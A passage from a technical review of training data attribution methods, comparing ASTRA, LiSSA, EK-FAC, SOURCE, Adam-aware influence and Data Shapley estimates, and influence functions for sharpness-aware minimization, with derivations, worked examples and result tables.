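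2. For each query, start from EK-FAC's own solution, $(P + \tilde{\lambda}I)^{-1}v$.
3. Draw a random batch of training data and calculate the remainder.
4. Multiply the remainder by EK-FAC's inverse and add a fraction α of the result to $s$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few hundred times, reducing α along the way, then take the dot product of $s$ with each training gradient.

ASTRA preconditions its steps with EK-FAC, so it takes longer steps in directions where EK-FAC's curvature estimate is low and shorter steps where it is high. LiSSA uses the same small step size in every direction. If EK-FAC were exact, a single ASTRA step with α = 1 would reach the solution from any starting point. In practice, the speed of convergence depends on how much the ratio of the true curvature to EK-FAC's estimate varies across directions. This ratio usually varies far less than the curvature itself.

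In the two-weight example, suppose EK-FAC estimates the curvatures as 80 and 1.5 instead of 100 and 1. Its influence estimate is then −0.54, compared with the exact −0.9. With full data, no damping and α = 1, each ASTRA step multiplies the error by −0.25 in the steep direction and by 1/3 in the flat one. The estimate moves to −0.80 after one step and −0.86 after two, and the flat component is within 1% of its exact value after four steps. LiSSA needed about 900 steps to reach the same accuracy.

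Errors in EK-FAC, which ASTRA uses as the preconditioner $P$, affect only the speed of the iteration, as long as the step size is small enough for it to converge. The average update is zero only when $(G + \lambda I)s = v$, and that equation does not contain $P$. ASTRA therefore removes the errors that come from treating layers separately and from K-FAC's factors. It still uses the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, so its results don't show whether the true Hessian would give more accurate influence scores.

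ASTRA was also easier to tune. Wang and colleagues tried learning rates from 1 down to 0.00001 on four datasets. LiSSA's LDS was very sensitive to the learning rate, and its best value varied between 0.01 and 1, whereas 0.01 worked for ASTRA on all four datasets. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. The extra steps add a modest amount of computation to a search of the whole training set, which already requires computing the gradient of every training example.

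### Tests against retraining

Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA in seven settings: two regression tasks, handwritten digits, clothing images with and without noisy labels, CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Most of the training sets had only about 900 to 6,100 examples. In each setting, they retrained the model on 100 random halves of the data, using 10 seeds per half for GPT-2, 50 for image classifiers and 100 for regression.

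The comparison used the same damping for EK-FAC and ASTRA in each setting, so any difference between their scores came from how accurately each method approximated the inverse Hessian. ASTRA had a higher linear datamodeling score (LDS) in almost every setting. Its LDS was often about 0.5 with one model and 0.6 after averaging over several.

The largest improvement was on ResNet-9, where averaged ASTRA scores reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image. EK-FAC handles this by assuming that the derivatives at different positions are uncorrelated and have the same statistics, and ASTRA corrects the resulting error.

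The ResNet-9 result also weakens one argument for ignoring the Hessian. Kreer and colleagues' sampling method, which uses no Hessian, roughly matched EK-FAC on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network. If EK-FAC is unusually inaccurate on convolutional networks, matching it there does not show that an accurate inverse Hessian is unnecessary. But the two groups trained their networks differently, and nobody has compared the sampling method directly with ASTRA.

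Averaging over seeds helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC. On the clothing images, much of the benefit of the better inverse appeared only after averaging. Averaging cancels random differences between models but doesn't remove a bias that EK-FAC has in all of them. With a single model, the random part may be large enough to hide the bias. This may also be why the solver's error looked unimportant in the 2022 breakdown, which examined single deletions without averaging over many seeds.

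Single-model ASTRA also did better than TracIn and TRAK in most settings. TracIn used several checkpoints, so in these tests an accurate inverse at the final weights was usually worth more than extra checkpoints without curvature. (The researchers did not run TRAK on GPT-2.)

A better inverse can also help the trajectory-based method SOURCE, which divides training into segments and solves a problem much like an inverse-Hessian-vector product for each. Wang and colleagues replaced EK-FAC's solution with ASTRA's in each of three segments, which raised the LDS in most settings. SOURCE also uses EK-FAC to calculate how later segments shrink the effects of earlier ones, and they found no evidence that improving this part helped. A fair comparison of final-weight and trajectory-based methods therefore has to use an equally good solver for both.

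In principle, ASTRA's influence functions need only the final weights, but in these tests their damping depended on details of the training run. Wang and colleagues followed SOURCE's derivation, which sets the damping for a segment to 1/(learning rate × number of steps). This gave 0.0052 for the standard clothing task and 0.10 for the version with noisy labels, where training stopped after three epochs. Someone who has downloaded a finished model may have to guess the learning rate and number of steps.

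### Why stopping early acts like damping

The amount of extra damping that comes from stopping LiSSA early depends on the step size and the number of steps. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue σ, $J$ steps from zero on the full dataset add up the first $J$ terms of a geometric series. They multiply the gradient by the same factor as $J$ steps of unrolled training, with λ added to the curvature:

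$$\frac{1 - \left(1 - \alpha(\sigma + \lambda)\right)^J}{\sigma + \lambda} \approx \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha J(\sigma + \lambda)}}{\sigma + \lambda}$$

The approximation holds when each step is small. In a steep direction the exponential vanishes, and the multiplier is $1/(\sigma + \lambda)$, the correct damped value. In a very flat direction, where $\alpha J(\sigma + \lambda)$ is much less than 1, the multiplier is close to $\alpha J$. A simpler expression behaves the same way at both ends:

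$$\frac{1}{\sigma + \lambda + \dfrac{1}{\alpha J}}$$

Stopping after $J$ steps therefore adds a damping of roughly $1/(\alpha J)$ to the chosen λ. Between the two ends, the exponential formula gives values up to 30% higher than the simpler one. In the two-weight example, 100 steps with α = 0.005 add a damping of about 2. The flat component would then be 0.33, but the iteration reaches 0.39. Both are far below the exact value of 1.

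Wang and colleagues then measured how much the flat directions matter. Using EK-FAC's eigenvectors, they restricted the solution to directions with eigenvalues above a threshold, which they lowered tenfold at a time from 0.1 to 0.00001, and calculated the LDS at each threshold. Removing the flatter directions lowered the LDS considerably on both handwritten digits and clothing images. The solution converged first in the steep directions, but the LDS kept rising as it converged in the flatter ones.

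The researchers set the damping in this experiment to only 0.0001 so that the effect of flat directions would be visible. LiSSA's step size on the digits was 0.1, so after 1,000 steps the implicit damping would still be 0.01, 100 times the chosen value. Reaching the chosen value would take 100,000 steps.

This finding suggests that the cutoff in the comparison by Hong and colleagues, which discarded all directions with very small eigenvalues, may have removed some useful signal. If so, the scores in that comparison would understate the value of the best matrices. But the experiment behind this finding does not show that less damping is always better, because it covers only two simple image datasets and fully connected networks, and it identifies flat directions with EK-FAC's approximate eigenvectors.

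### When the true Hessian did worse

The ordering of Hong and colleagues seems to conflict with the tests of Wei and colleagues, in which LiSSA predicted further training less well with the true Hessian than with the Gauss-Newton matrix. Negative eigenvalues may explain the conflict. The damped solution that Wei and colleagues derive requires damping larger than the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue, and the 0.01 they used may have been too small. For example, if the Hessian had an eigenvalue of −0.05, damping would raise it only to −0.04. With a step size of 1/50, one of those they tried, each step of LiSSA would then multiply the error in that direction by 1.0008. That growth is slow enough to miss, but after the 5,000 steps they ran, LiSSA would have multiplied the gradient's component in that direction by about 1,340, and this one direction could dominate the score. If the Gauss-Newton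 matrix had zero curvature in the same direction, LiSSA would multiply the component by only 63.

Hong and colleagues avoided this instability by inverting the Hessian directly from its eigenvalues, including the negative ones. Their result therefore reflects the matrix itself, while Wei and colleagues' result also depends on whether LiSSA could solve the equation. The similarity to further training increased with heavier damping, as expected if negative eigenvalues were causing problems. But heavier damping also moves the estimate towards the plain dot product of gradients, which matched short further training well, so either could explain the increase.

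The different targets could matter even with a perfect solver. In a direction with curvature −0.05, a hundred steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 multiply an example's gradient by about +13. The inverse Hessian multiplies it by −20, which has the wrong sign. A damped Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out negative curvature and so cannot produce a negative multiplier, which may make it better at predicting a short period of further training. This does not explain why the true Hessian was so much better at predicting retraining after 10 epochs, when negative curvature should also have been common. The lack of damping in that experiment is one possible reason.

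Wei and colleagues also found that EK-FAC was less accurate than LiSSA with the Gauss-Newton matrix on the three smaller tabular datasets, but at least as accurate on the largest one, on CIFAR-10 and on film reviews. The solver may explain this result too. LiSSA ran for 5,000 steps with step sizes from 1/10 to 1/500, which gave implicit damping from 0.002 to 0.1. The networks with the steepest curvature used the smaller step sizes, so their damping was stronger.

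Researchers could test whether the solver or the target caused the disagreement by using the network that Wei and colleagues trained to predict concrete strength. That network has about 18,000 weights, so its Hessian would take up only about 1.3 GB. They could invert the Hessian directly at several levels of damping and compare the resulting scores with the effects of both further training and retraining.

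## Whether unfinished training, several stages or the optimizer make the trajectory necessary

Even an exact inverse Hessian describes the loss only around the final weights. If a developer stops training early, trains on several datasets in sequence, or uses an optimizer that rescales each weight's step, those weights may not contain enough information to predict the result of retraining. SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, approximates full unrolling from a few checkpoints, so its results give some indication of how much of the trajectory is needed for that prediction.

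### From a product of steps to a matrix exponential

Unrolling expresses the effect of deletion on the final weights as a sum over training steps. With $g_k$ for the example's gradient at step $k$,

$$\Delta_T = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\frac{\eta_k}{N}\,(I - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I - \eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\,g_k$$

Each term is the push from one step, reduced by all the steps after it.

SOURCE averages this sum over the possible orders of the batches, so it doesn't require a record of which steps used the example. It then cuts training into $L$ segments and treats them as statistically independent. Within segment $\ell$, which has $K_\ell$ steps, it replaces the Hessian, the example's gradient and the learning rate with their averages $\bar H_\ell$, $\bar g_\ell$ and $\bar\eta_\ell$.

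Every step in a segment now multiplies an existing displacement of the weights by the same matrix, so the long product becomes a power, and the power is close to an exponential:

$$(I - \bar\eta_\ell \bar H_\ell)^{K_\ell} \approx \exp(-\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell \bar H_\ell) = \bar S_\ell$$

The exponential of a symmetric matrix has the same eigenvectors as the matrix, and its eigenvalues are the exponentials of the original ones. The pushes within the segment form a geometric series, which adds up to

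$$\bar r_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\left[I - \exp(-\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell \bar H_\ell)\right]\bar H_\ell^{-1}\,\bar g_\ell$$

The full estimate carries each segment's contribution through the later segments:

$$\text{influence}(z_m) \approx \nabla f(z_q, \theta_T)^\top \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar S_L \cdots \bar S_{\ell+1}\,\bar r_\ell$$

Along an eigenvector with curvature σ, a segment therefore multiplies the example's average gradient by

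$$\frac{1 - e^{-\bar\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

The table gives this factor for a segment of 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, so that $\bar\eta K = 10$.

| Curvature | SOURCE | Inverse Hessian | Plain gradient sum | Share of an earlier displacement that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 10 | 10 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 100 | 10 | 90% |
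| 0.0001 | 10.0 | 10,000 | 10 | 99.9% |

As in full unrolling, the factor matches the inverse Hessian in steep directions and a plain gradient sum like HYDRA's in flat ones. Training erases old displacements in steep directions but keeps them in flat ones, as the last column shows.

The exponential itself loses little accuracy when the steps are small. In the two-weight example, 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.005 give an influence of −0.293, compared with −0.294 from the exact product. The assumption that gradients and curvature are constant is more doubtful. Adding segments weakens this assumption but requires more computation.

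SOURCE estimates the averages from gradients and EK-FAC factors computed at each checkpoint. EK-FAC is suitable because it supplies eigenvectors and eigenvalues, so SOURCE only has to apply the exponential to each eigenvalue. It also has no negative eigenvalues, which the exponential would turn into rapid growth.

### Models that stopped early

Bae and colleagues found a clear advantage for SOURCE even near convergence, where trajectory records should in theory add little. The table shows LDS results for a small fully connected network that they trained for 20 epochs on about 6,000 clothing images. SOURCE used six checkpoints in three segments.

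| Method | Uses curvature | Uses the trajectory | LDS, one run | LDS, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | Yes | No | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| HYDRA | No | Yes | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | No | Yes | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | Yes | No | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, weights averaged within segments | Yes | Yes | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | Yes | Yes | 0.46 | 0.53 |

These scores are from 2024, and ASTRA has since improved on EK-FAC for both influence functions and SOURCE, but they are still useful for comparing the two methods with the same curvature approximation. TracIn and HYDRA, which follow the trajectory without using curvature, both did worse than influence functions, which use curvature but don't follow the trajectory. Influence functions averaged over ten training runs matched SOURCE from a single run. SOURCE also had the highest single-run LDS on the other regression, image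 and text tasks, and with ten runs it came first on every task except CIFAR-10.

For the harder test, Bae and colleagues corrupted 30% of the labels or target values in the clothing and concrete-strength datasets and trained for only three epochs. TracIn and SOURCE used checkpoints from the end of each epoch. Influence functions did worse than TracIn on both datasets, reversing the earlier order, and SOURCE did best. The paper shows these scores only in a chart.

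This test changed the labels and the length of training together. A separate experiment with linear and logistic regression isolates the effect of training length. Their losses are convex, so the optimizer cannot end up in a different local minimum. After three epochs, SOURCE with a single segment predicted the results of retraining better than influence functions did for every subset size, and the gap narrowed as training went on. At the exact minimum, influence functions were highly accurate even for the removal of a single training example. Unfinished training is therefore enough to make influence functions less accurate, even when the loss is convex.

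These comparisons may overstate how much of the trajectory is needed, though. Bae and colleagues gave influence functions a damping of only 0.00000001, which allowed multipliers of up to 100 million in very flat directions. The three-epoch clothing run had about 280 steps and an effective learning rate of 0.1 (the nominal 0.01, multiplied by ten to account for momentum). SOURCE's approximation therefore limits the multiplier in any direction to about 28, the product of the two. A damping of 1/28, or about 0.036, would have removed most of the difference between the methods' multipliers. Calculating this damping requires only the learning rate, momentum setting and number of steps, not checkpoints.

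Damping can't replace the checkpoints entirely. If a network learns an example early, the example's gradient is close to zero by the end of training, and the influence function gives it a score near zero whatever the damping. The example's early effect on the weights may still remain in the flat directions of the loss. SOURCE includes this effect because it averages gradients from earlier checkpoints. The published scores do not separate this benefit from that of better damping.

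### Training in stages

When training has two stages, an example from the first stage pushes the weights only during that stage, and the second stage then wears the effect down. SOURCE's estimate has a single term,

$$\text{influence}(z_m) \approx \nabla f(z_q, \theta_T)^\top\, \bar S_2\, \bar r_1$$

where $\bar r_1$ is divided by the size of the first dataset alone.

Suppose the single-weight model trains to convergence on 1, 2 and 6, which puts $w$ at 3, and then takes ten steps on 9 and 11 with a learning rate of 0.1. It ends at 7.56. Without the 6, it would have started the second stage at 1.5 and ended at 7.04, so deleting the 6 changes the final weight by −0.52. If the first-stage checkpoints are all close to 3, SOURCE predicts a change of −1 for the first stage and multiplies it by $e^{-1}$, giving −0.37. Nearly all of the difference from the true effect is the usual linearization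 error. An influence function that treats the five numbers as one dataset gives $(7.56 - 6)/5 = +0.31$. The sign is wrong because the final weight is above 6, so the 6 would pull it down in a combined dataset, although it pulled the weight up in the real run.

Bae, Lin and colleagues report two experiments of this kind in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, the conference version of the SOURCE paper. In the first, a network trained on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then on digits rotated by 30 degrees. In the second, a ResNet-50 trained on cartoons, photographs and sketches, then on art paintings. In both, the queries came from the second stage, and the task was to predict how removing first-stage images would change the final model.

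SOURCE, with one segment per stage, had the highest LDS in both experiments, though these results also appear only in a chart. With a single training run, it usually scored higher than the other methods did when averaged over ten runs. Bae and colleagues also removed the training images that each method rated most helpful to a test digit and retrained the model. Removing the images SOURCE picked caused more misclassifications than removing those picked by the other methods, and the gap was larger than for models trained to near convergence on one dataset.

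The comparison was somewhat unfair to influence functions and TRAK, which cannot separate the two stages and had to treat them as one dataset. But anyone who has only the final weights faces the same limitation, and no choice of damping would correct the sign in the example above. Staged training is therefore the strongest argument for keeping a record of the training trajectory.

The record could be small. The formula requires the gradients and curvature from the first stage, and the learning rate and number of steps from the second. A single checkpoint from the end of the first stage might be enough to compute the gradients and curvature, and a developer who publishes both a base model and its fine-tuned version has already released one. An outsider would still need the data from both stages, and one checkpoint would miss examples the model had finished learning long before the first stage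 ended.

### What Adam changes

With momentum, each step follows a running average of past gradients, so an example keeps pushing the weights after its own step is over. Adam also divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones. In symbols, leaving out a correction for the first few steps,

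$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)(g_t^2 - v_{t-1}), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Adam's scaling can reverse the sign of a score. For example, a query gradient of (1, 1) and a training gradient of (10, −0.3) have a dot product of 9.7. If gradients for the two weights are typically about 10 and 0.1 in size, Adam rescales the training gradient to be proportional to (1, −3), and the dot product becomes −2.

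The choice of optimizer stops mattering if training reaches a unique minimum, and SOURCE's version for Adam is consistent with this. With $\bar P$ for the diagonal matrix of Adam's scaling factors in a segment, the segment's contribution is roughly

$$\bar r \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(\bar H + \frac{1}{\bar\eta K}\,\bar P^{-1}\right)^{-1}\bar g$$

In steep directions, the Hessian outweighs the second term, so the optimizer has little effect. In flat directions, the second term acts as damping, which differs for each weight and is stronger where gradients have been large. Saving Adam's running average $v$ with the final weights might therefore supply much of what a final-weight method lacks, but people who download a model usually don't get $v$.

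Most trajectory methods also need a correction for the optimizer, because they assume plain gradient descent. LESS, a 2024 method for choosing fine-tuning data, adds Adam's scaling to TracIn. *OptiSelect* (2026) reports that, for models trained with Adam, LESS consistently chose better data than selection that assumed plain gradient descent.

### In-Run Data Shapley

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory. It averages the contribution of an example $z$ over all possible subsets $S$ of the other examples, with $U(S)$ for the performance of a model trained on $S$:

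$$\phi_z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\binom{N-1}{k-1}^{-1}\sum_{|S|=k-1}\left[U(S \cup \{z\}) - U(S)\right]$$

Influence, by contrast, is only the effect of removing the example from the full dataset. Computing Shapley values exactly would require a training run on every subset of the data. In-Run Data Shapley avoids this by computing Shapley values within each training step and adding them up over the run. The values for a step are based on how the validation loss would have changed in that step if the batch had contained only some of its examples. For plain gradient descent, the first-order approximation is a dot product of gradients, as in TracIn.

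Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, adapted the method. Once higher-order terms are dropped, the part of the score that differs between examples in a batch is proportional to

$$\eta_t\,(1-\beta_1)\,\nabla L(z_q, \theta_t)^\top\,\frac{\nabla L(z, \theta_t)}{\sqrt{v_{t-1}}+\epsilon}$$

In their main result, scores for plain gradient descent correlated at only about 0.11 with true contributions under Adam, while the Adam-aware scores correlated at above 0.99. "True contribution" means the difference in validation loss between taking one Adam step with the example and taking it without the example, so it involves no retraining. An Adam-aware first-order formula should predict a single small step almost perfectly, so the 0.99 mainly confirms the algebra and is not comparable to an LDS. The target also leaves out effects after that step. With the usual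 $\beta_1 = 0.9$, only a tenth of a gradient is applied in its own step, and momentum applies the rest in later steps.

The 0.11 is harder to interpret because it seems to come from comparing scores from two separate training runs, one with each optimizer. Within a single Adam run, the true contributions correlated at 0.84 with the plain scores and at 0.999 with the Adam-aware scores. The error from assuming the wrong optimizer for one step is therefore much smaller than one would infer from the 0.11, though still substantial. Ding and colleagues also estimated Shapley values by retraining on random subsets, and found a correlation of 0.058 between the values for the two optimizers. Seed noise could account for a good deal of that disagreement, and the same comparison between two Adam runs would show how much.

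In tests closer to practical use, they trained DistilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million weights, on Wikipedia text and had another model write variants of a training passage. They then checked how close to the top each method ranked the original among about 1,000 passages. For heavily reworded variants, the original's average rank was 97 with the Adam-aware scores, 193 with the plain ones and 153 with influence functions. When the variant shared only the topic, the average ranks were 69, 233 and 150, respectively. These tests measure how well the methods retrieve related text, which isn't necessarily the text with the most influence.

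In a test that did involve retraining, they fine-tuned a small language model on 5,000 film-review sentences with AdamW, a variant of Adam that applies weight decay separately. Accuracy was 88.8% after removing the 10% of examples with the lowest Adam-aware scores, 87.0% after removing a random 10%, and 85.6% after removing the highest-scoring 10%. They tested the plain scores only on models trained by gradient descent with momentum, so the result does not show that those scores would have been worse at choosing which examples to remove for AdamW.

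### How accurate the trajectory methods are

In May 2026, Deng and colleagues published a broader analysis of trajectory methods that sorts their errors into three classes. Configuration errors arise when the formula does not match the real training procedure, for instance its optimizer, batches or learning rates. Algorithmic errors come from approximations such as the straight-line extrapolation from a small change to a full deletion. System errors come from rounding and from graphics processors that give slightly different results each time, and they also affect retraining.

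Replaying the training log takes care of batches and learning rates, which leaves the optimizer as the main configuration error. Their correction, AdamW-influence, tracks how a deletion changes Adam's two running averages along with the weights. After the step with the deletion, and with small correction terms left out, the predicted changes follow

$$\Delta m_t = \beta_1 \Delta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) H_t\,\Delta\theta_t$$

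$$\Delta v_t = \beta_2 \Delta v_{t-1} + 2(1-\beta_2)\, g_t \odot H_t\,\Delta\theta_t$$

$$\Delta\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t\gamma)\,\Delta\theta_t - \eta_t\left[\frac{\Delta m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}} - \frac{m_t \odot \Delta v_t}{2\,v_t^{3/2}}\right]$$

Here γ is the weight decay, and ⊙ and the fractions act on each weight separately. Deleting a sample can therefore continue to affect training through the running averages, which *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (2026) also discusses.

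To test it, Deng and colleagues removed one example from one update, kept the rest of the run the same, and measured the change in final validation loss. The table gives the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured changes. "SGD-influence" here is the fast version from data value embedding, which assumes plain gradient descent.

| Model and data | Steps | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
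|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, digits | 78 | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Same | 78 | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 78 | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Same | 78 | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 48 | 0.0001 | 0.672 | 0.321 |
| Same, twice the data | 96 | 0.0001 | 0.327 | 0.158 |
| Same, twice the data | 96 | 0.00001 | 0.785 | 0.393 |
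| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 64 | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Same | 64 | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Matching the optimizer helped in every setting and roughly doubled the correlation on GPT-2. The reverse check supports attributing this gain to the match. When the fully connected network was trained with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, SGD-influence scored 0.707 and AdamW-influence scored 0.047.

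In absolute terms, though, the corrected method scored only 0.2 on a tiny network after 78 steps at 0.001, an ordinary learning rate for Adam. Its best scores come from runs in which the weights barely moved. Adam rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step, so 78 steps at 0.00001 shift each weight by less than about 0.001. On GPT-2, doubling the number of steps halved the correlation at the higher learning rate but only reduced it from 0.810 to 0.785 at the lower one.

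Deng and colleagues attribute the remaining error mainly to linearization, since each step adds some error and larger steps add more, but linearization cannot explain all of it. For the convolutional network with plain gradient descent, lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 reduced SGD-influence's correlation from 0.81 to 0.60, and it stayed near 0.61 at still lower rates. The fast methods also replace each batch's Hessian with products of gradients and, in this test, kept only a random subset of the weights, and lowering the learning rate removes neither approximation.

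They also derive a way to estimate which scores to distrust. For weight $i$, the error that step $t$ adds has a size of roughly

$$\eta_t\left(\frac{\|\Delta\theta_t\|^2}{\sqrt{v_{t,i}}} + \frac{[H_t\,\Delta\theta_t]_i^2}{v_{t,i}}\right)$$

The error grows with the square of the predicted displacement, so the examples that move the weights furthest have the least reliable estimates. On both digit networks, the estimated errors had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the measured errors across 4,992 training examples. Estimating the error takes one extra Hessian-vector product per step and no retraining. However, the estimate is of the error in the weights, and a large error there may barely affect a particular query.

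Their practical advice concerns choosing data during training. At each step, the software draws a batch of candidates, predicts how each would change the validation loss $K$ steps later, and trains on those predicted to lower it most. A longer horizon $K$ captures more of an example's later effects but accumulates more error. On handwritten digits, the best $K$ was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001, so they recommend tuning $K$ and the learning rate together. They also recommend matching the formula to the optimizer. Unless the learning rate is small or training is short, they recommend short or moderate horizons over scores from a whole completed run.

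Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on half of the candidate examples, reached a perplexity of 1.89 on held-out questions (lower is better) when the examples were selected during training with AdamW-influence. Using SGD-influence instead gave 2.03, and using AdamW-influence scores from a completed run gave 1.96. The two AdamW-influence methods differ in more than their horizon, because selection during training also adapts to the current model.

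None of these experiments includes influence functions, and only a trajectory method can represent the target used, a deletion from a single update in a fixed run. The experiments show that recording the trajectory does not guarantee accuracy.

### What each family has to store and compute

The table compares what an investigator needs before and after training.

| Method | Record of training | Work after training | Cost of a new query |
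|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | None | Curvature factors for one model | One solve, plus a gradient for every training example |
| TracIn | A few checkpoints, learning rates | None | Gradients at every checkpoint |
| SOURCE | About six checkpoints, learning rates | Curvature factors at every checkpoint | Gradients at every checkpoint |
| Data value embedding | Compressed gradient for each use of an example | One backward pass over the records | One dot product per stored vector |
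| AdamW-influence | The same, plus Adam's running averages | About three times as much computation | One dot product per stored vector |
| In-Run Data Shapley | None, but the query must be known in advance | None | Another training run |
| MAGIC | A reproducible run and some saved states | None | Three to five training runs' worth of compute |

Storage is a minor issue for SOURCE, since six copies of GPT-2 small take about 3 GB. Computation is a bigger one, because SOURCE has to calculate the curvature factors and training gradients six times instead of once. The 20-hour EK-FAC search that Li and colleagues ran on GPT-2 small would therefore take about five days with SOURCE. A faster version averages the weights within each of three segments, which halves the extra work. Its LDS on the clothing images was 0.04 lower.

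Methods that store a gradient for every example at every step depend on compression. Without it, AdamW-influence would record about 17 GB per step for GPT-2 small with batches of 32. Its working matrix would be even larger, because its size grows with the square of the number of weights. Data value embedding compresses by random projection, but this would mix the weights together, and Adam scales each weight separately. AdamW-influence therefore keeps a random subset of the weights and averages the results over several subsets.

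In-Run Data Shapley has the lowest overhead for a developer who knows the queries before training. On GPT-2 small, Ding and colleagues' version processed 88 examples per second, compared with 92 for training without attribution, and used almost no extra memory. But it calculates each step's scores from the query's gradient at that step, so a question that comes up after deployment, such as why the model gave a particular wrong answer, would need another training run.

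A developer who does not yet know which questions about influence will come up can still keep a useful record with little storage. The learning-rate schedule takes almost no space, and a few checkpoints, including one from the end of each training stage, are enough for SOURCE. For a model trained with Adam, the developer should also save the running average of squared gradients with each checkpoint, which doubles the storage to about 1 GB per checkpoint for GPT-2 small.

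## Models trained with sharpness-aware objectives

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) changes the training objective, unlike Adam, which changes the path that training takes but still minimizes the average loss on the training data. The ordinary influence function assumes that the final weights minimize this average loss, so strictly speaking it does not apply to a model trained with SAM.

### Sharp and flat minima

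A minimum is sharp if the loss rises steeply around it and flat if the loss rises slowly. Moving a weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 at a minimum with curvature 100, but only by 0.005 at one with curvature 1. The two minima can have the same training loss, and networks at flat minima often do better on new data. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, therefore proposed minimizing the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

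$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|\psi\| \leq \rho} J(\theta + \psi) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

Here ψ is a perturbation of the weights, and the last term is ordinary weight decay.

Finding the exact worst case at every training step would take too long, so SAM approximates it with one step uphill. It computes the gradient of a batch, moves the weights a distance ρ along it (0.05 is a common choice), and computes a second gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and updates them with the second gradient. Leaving out weight decay,

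$$\psi(\theta) = \rho\,\frac{\nabla J(\theta)}{\|\nabla J(\theta)\|}, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla J\big(\theta_k + \psi(\theta_k)\big)$$

SAM reduced the test error of one CIFAR-10 classifier from 2.2% to 1.6%. In another network, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training was about 1.0 with SAM and 24 without it. This smaller eigenvalue should make LiSSA easier to run on SAM-trained models, since the largest eigenvalue limits LiSSA's step size.

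Deleting a training example from a SAM run removes its loss from the average, as in any training run, and also changes the gradient that determines the worst-case perturbation. This second effect can be larger than the full-dataset formula implies, because SAM computes the perturbation from a batch, or from the part of a batch on one processor. In a batch of 128, one example has a weight of 1/128 in that gradient, compared with 1/50,000 in a dataset of 50,000 examples.

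Retraining experiments suggest that SAM changes which training examples influence a network's predictions. *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Kim, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) compared SAM with ordinary training by measuring how much individual CIFAR-100 training images affected a network's chance of classifying test images correctly. Under SAM, the network relied more on unusual but correctly labelled images, such as tigers in water, and less on a small set of images that it had memorized almost completely. The scores for ordinary training came from an earlier public release, so other differences between the training runs may have contributed.

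### Three estimates for SAM

Ren, Jia and colleagues (2025) derived two influence estimates from the final weights and one from the training trajectory in *Attributing Data for Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. Let $\theta^*$ be the final weights, $\theta_\rho = \theta^* + \psi(\theta^*)$ the worst-case point near them, and $H_\rho$ the Hessian of the training loss at $\theta_\rho$.

The simplest estimate holds the perturbation fixed. It is the ordinary influence function with both the gradient and the Hessian moved to the worst-case point:

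$$\theta(D \setminus z_m) - \theta^* \approx \frac{1}{N}(H_\rho + \gamma I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m, \theta_\rho)$$

This ignores the fact that the perturbation changes when the weights move. The fuller version, SAM-HIF (Hessian-based influence function), includes the derivative of the perturbation with respect to the weights, $\Psi = d\psi/d\theta$:

$$\theta(D \setminus z_m) - \theta^* \approx \frac{1}{N}\left[(H_\rho + \gamma I)(I + \Psi)\right]^{-1}\nabla L(z_m, \theta_\rho)$$

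The trajectory estimate, SAM-GIF (gradient trajectory-based influence function), adds up the example's gradients at the perturbed weights over the steps that used it:

$$\text{SAM-GIF}(z_m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k:\, z_m \text{ used}} \eta_k\,\nabla L\big(z_m, \theta_k + \psi(\theta_k)\big)$$

In practice, the sum runs over a few checkpoints, an idea Ren and colleagues took from TracIn. Unlike TracIn, SAM-GIF uses the query's gradient only at the final weights, as HYDRA does. Like TracIn and HYDRA, it ignores curvature, and it also leaves out the example's effect on the perturbation.

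### Deriving the Hessian formula again

The derivation starts from the condition that holds at a minimum of the SAM objective. If the worst-case perturbation is exact and unique, Danskin's theorem allows the gradient to treat it as fixed, which gives

$$\nabla J(\theta_\rho) + \gamma\theta^* = 0$$

Full-batch SAM with the one-step perturbation comes to rest under the same condition, because its update also treats the perturbation as fixed.

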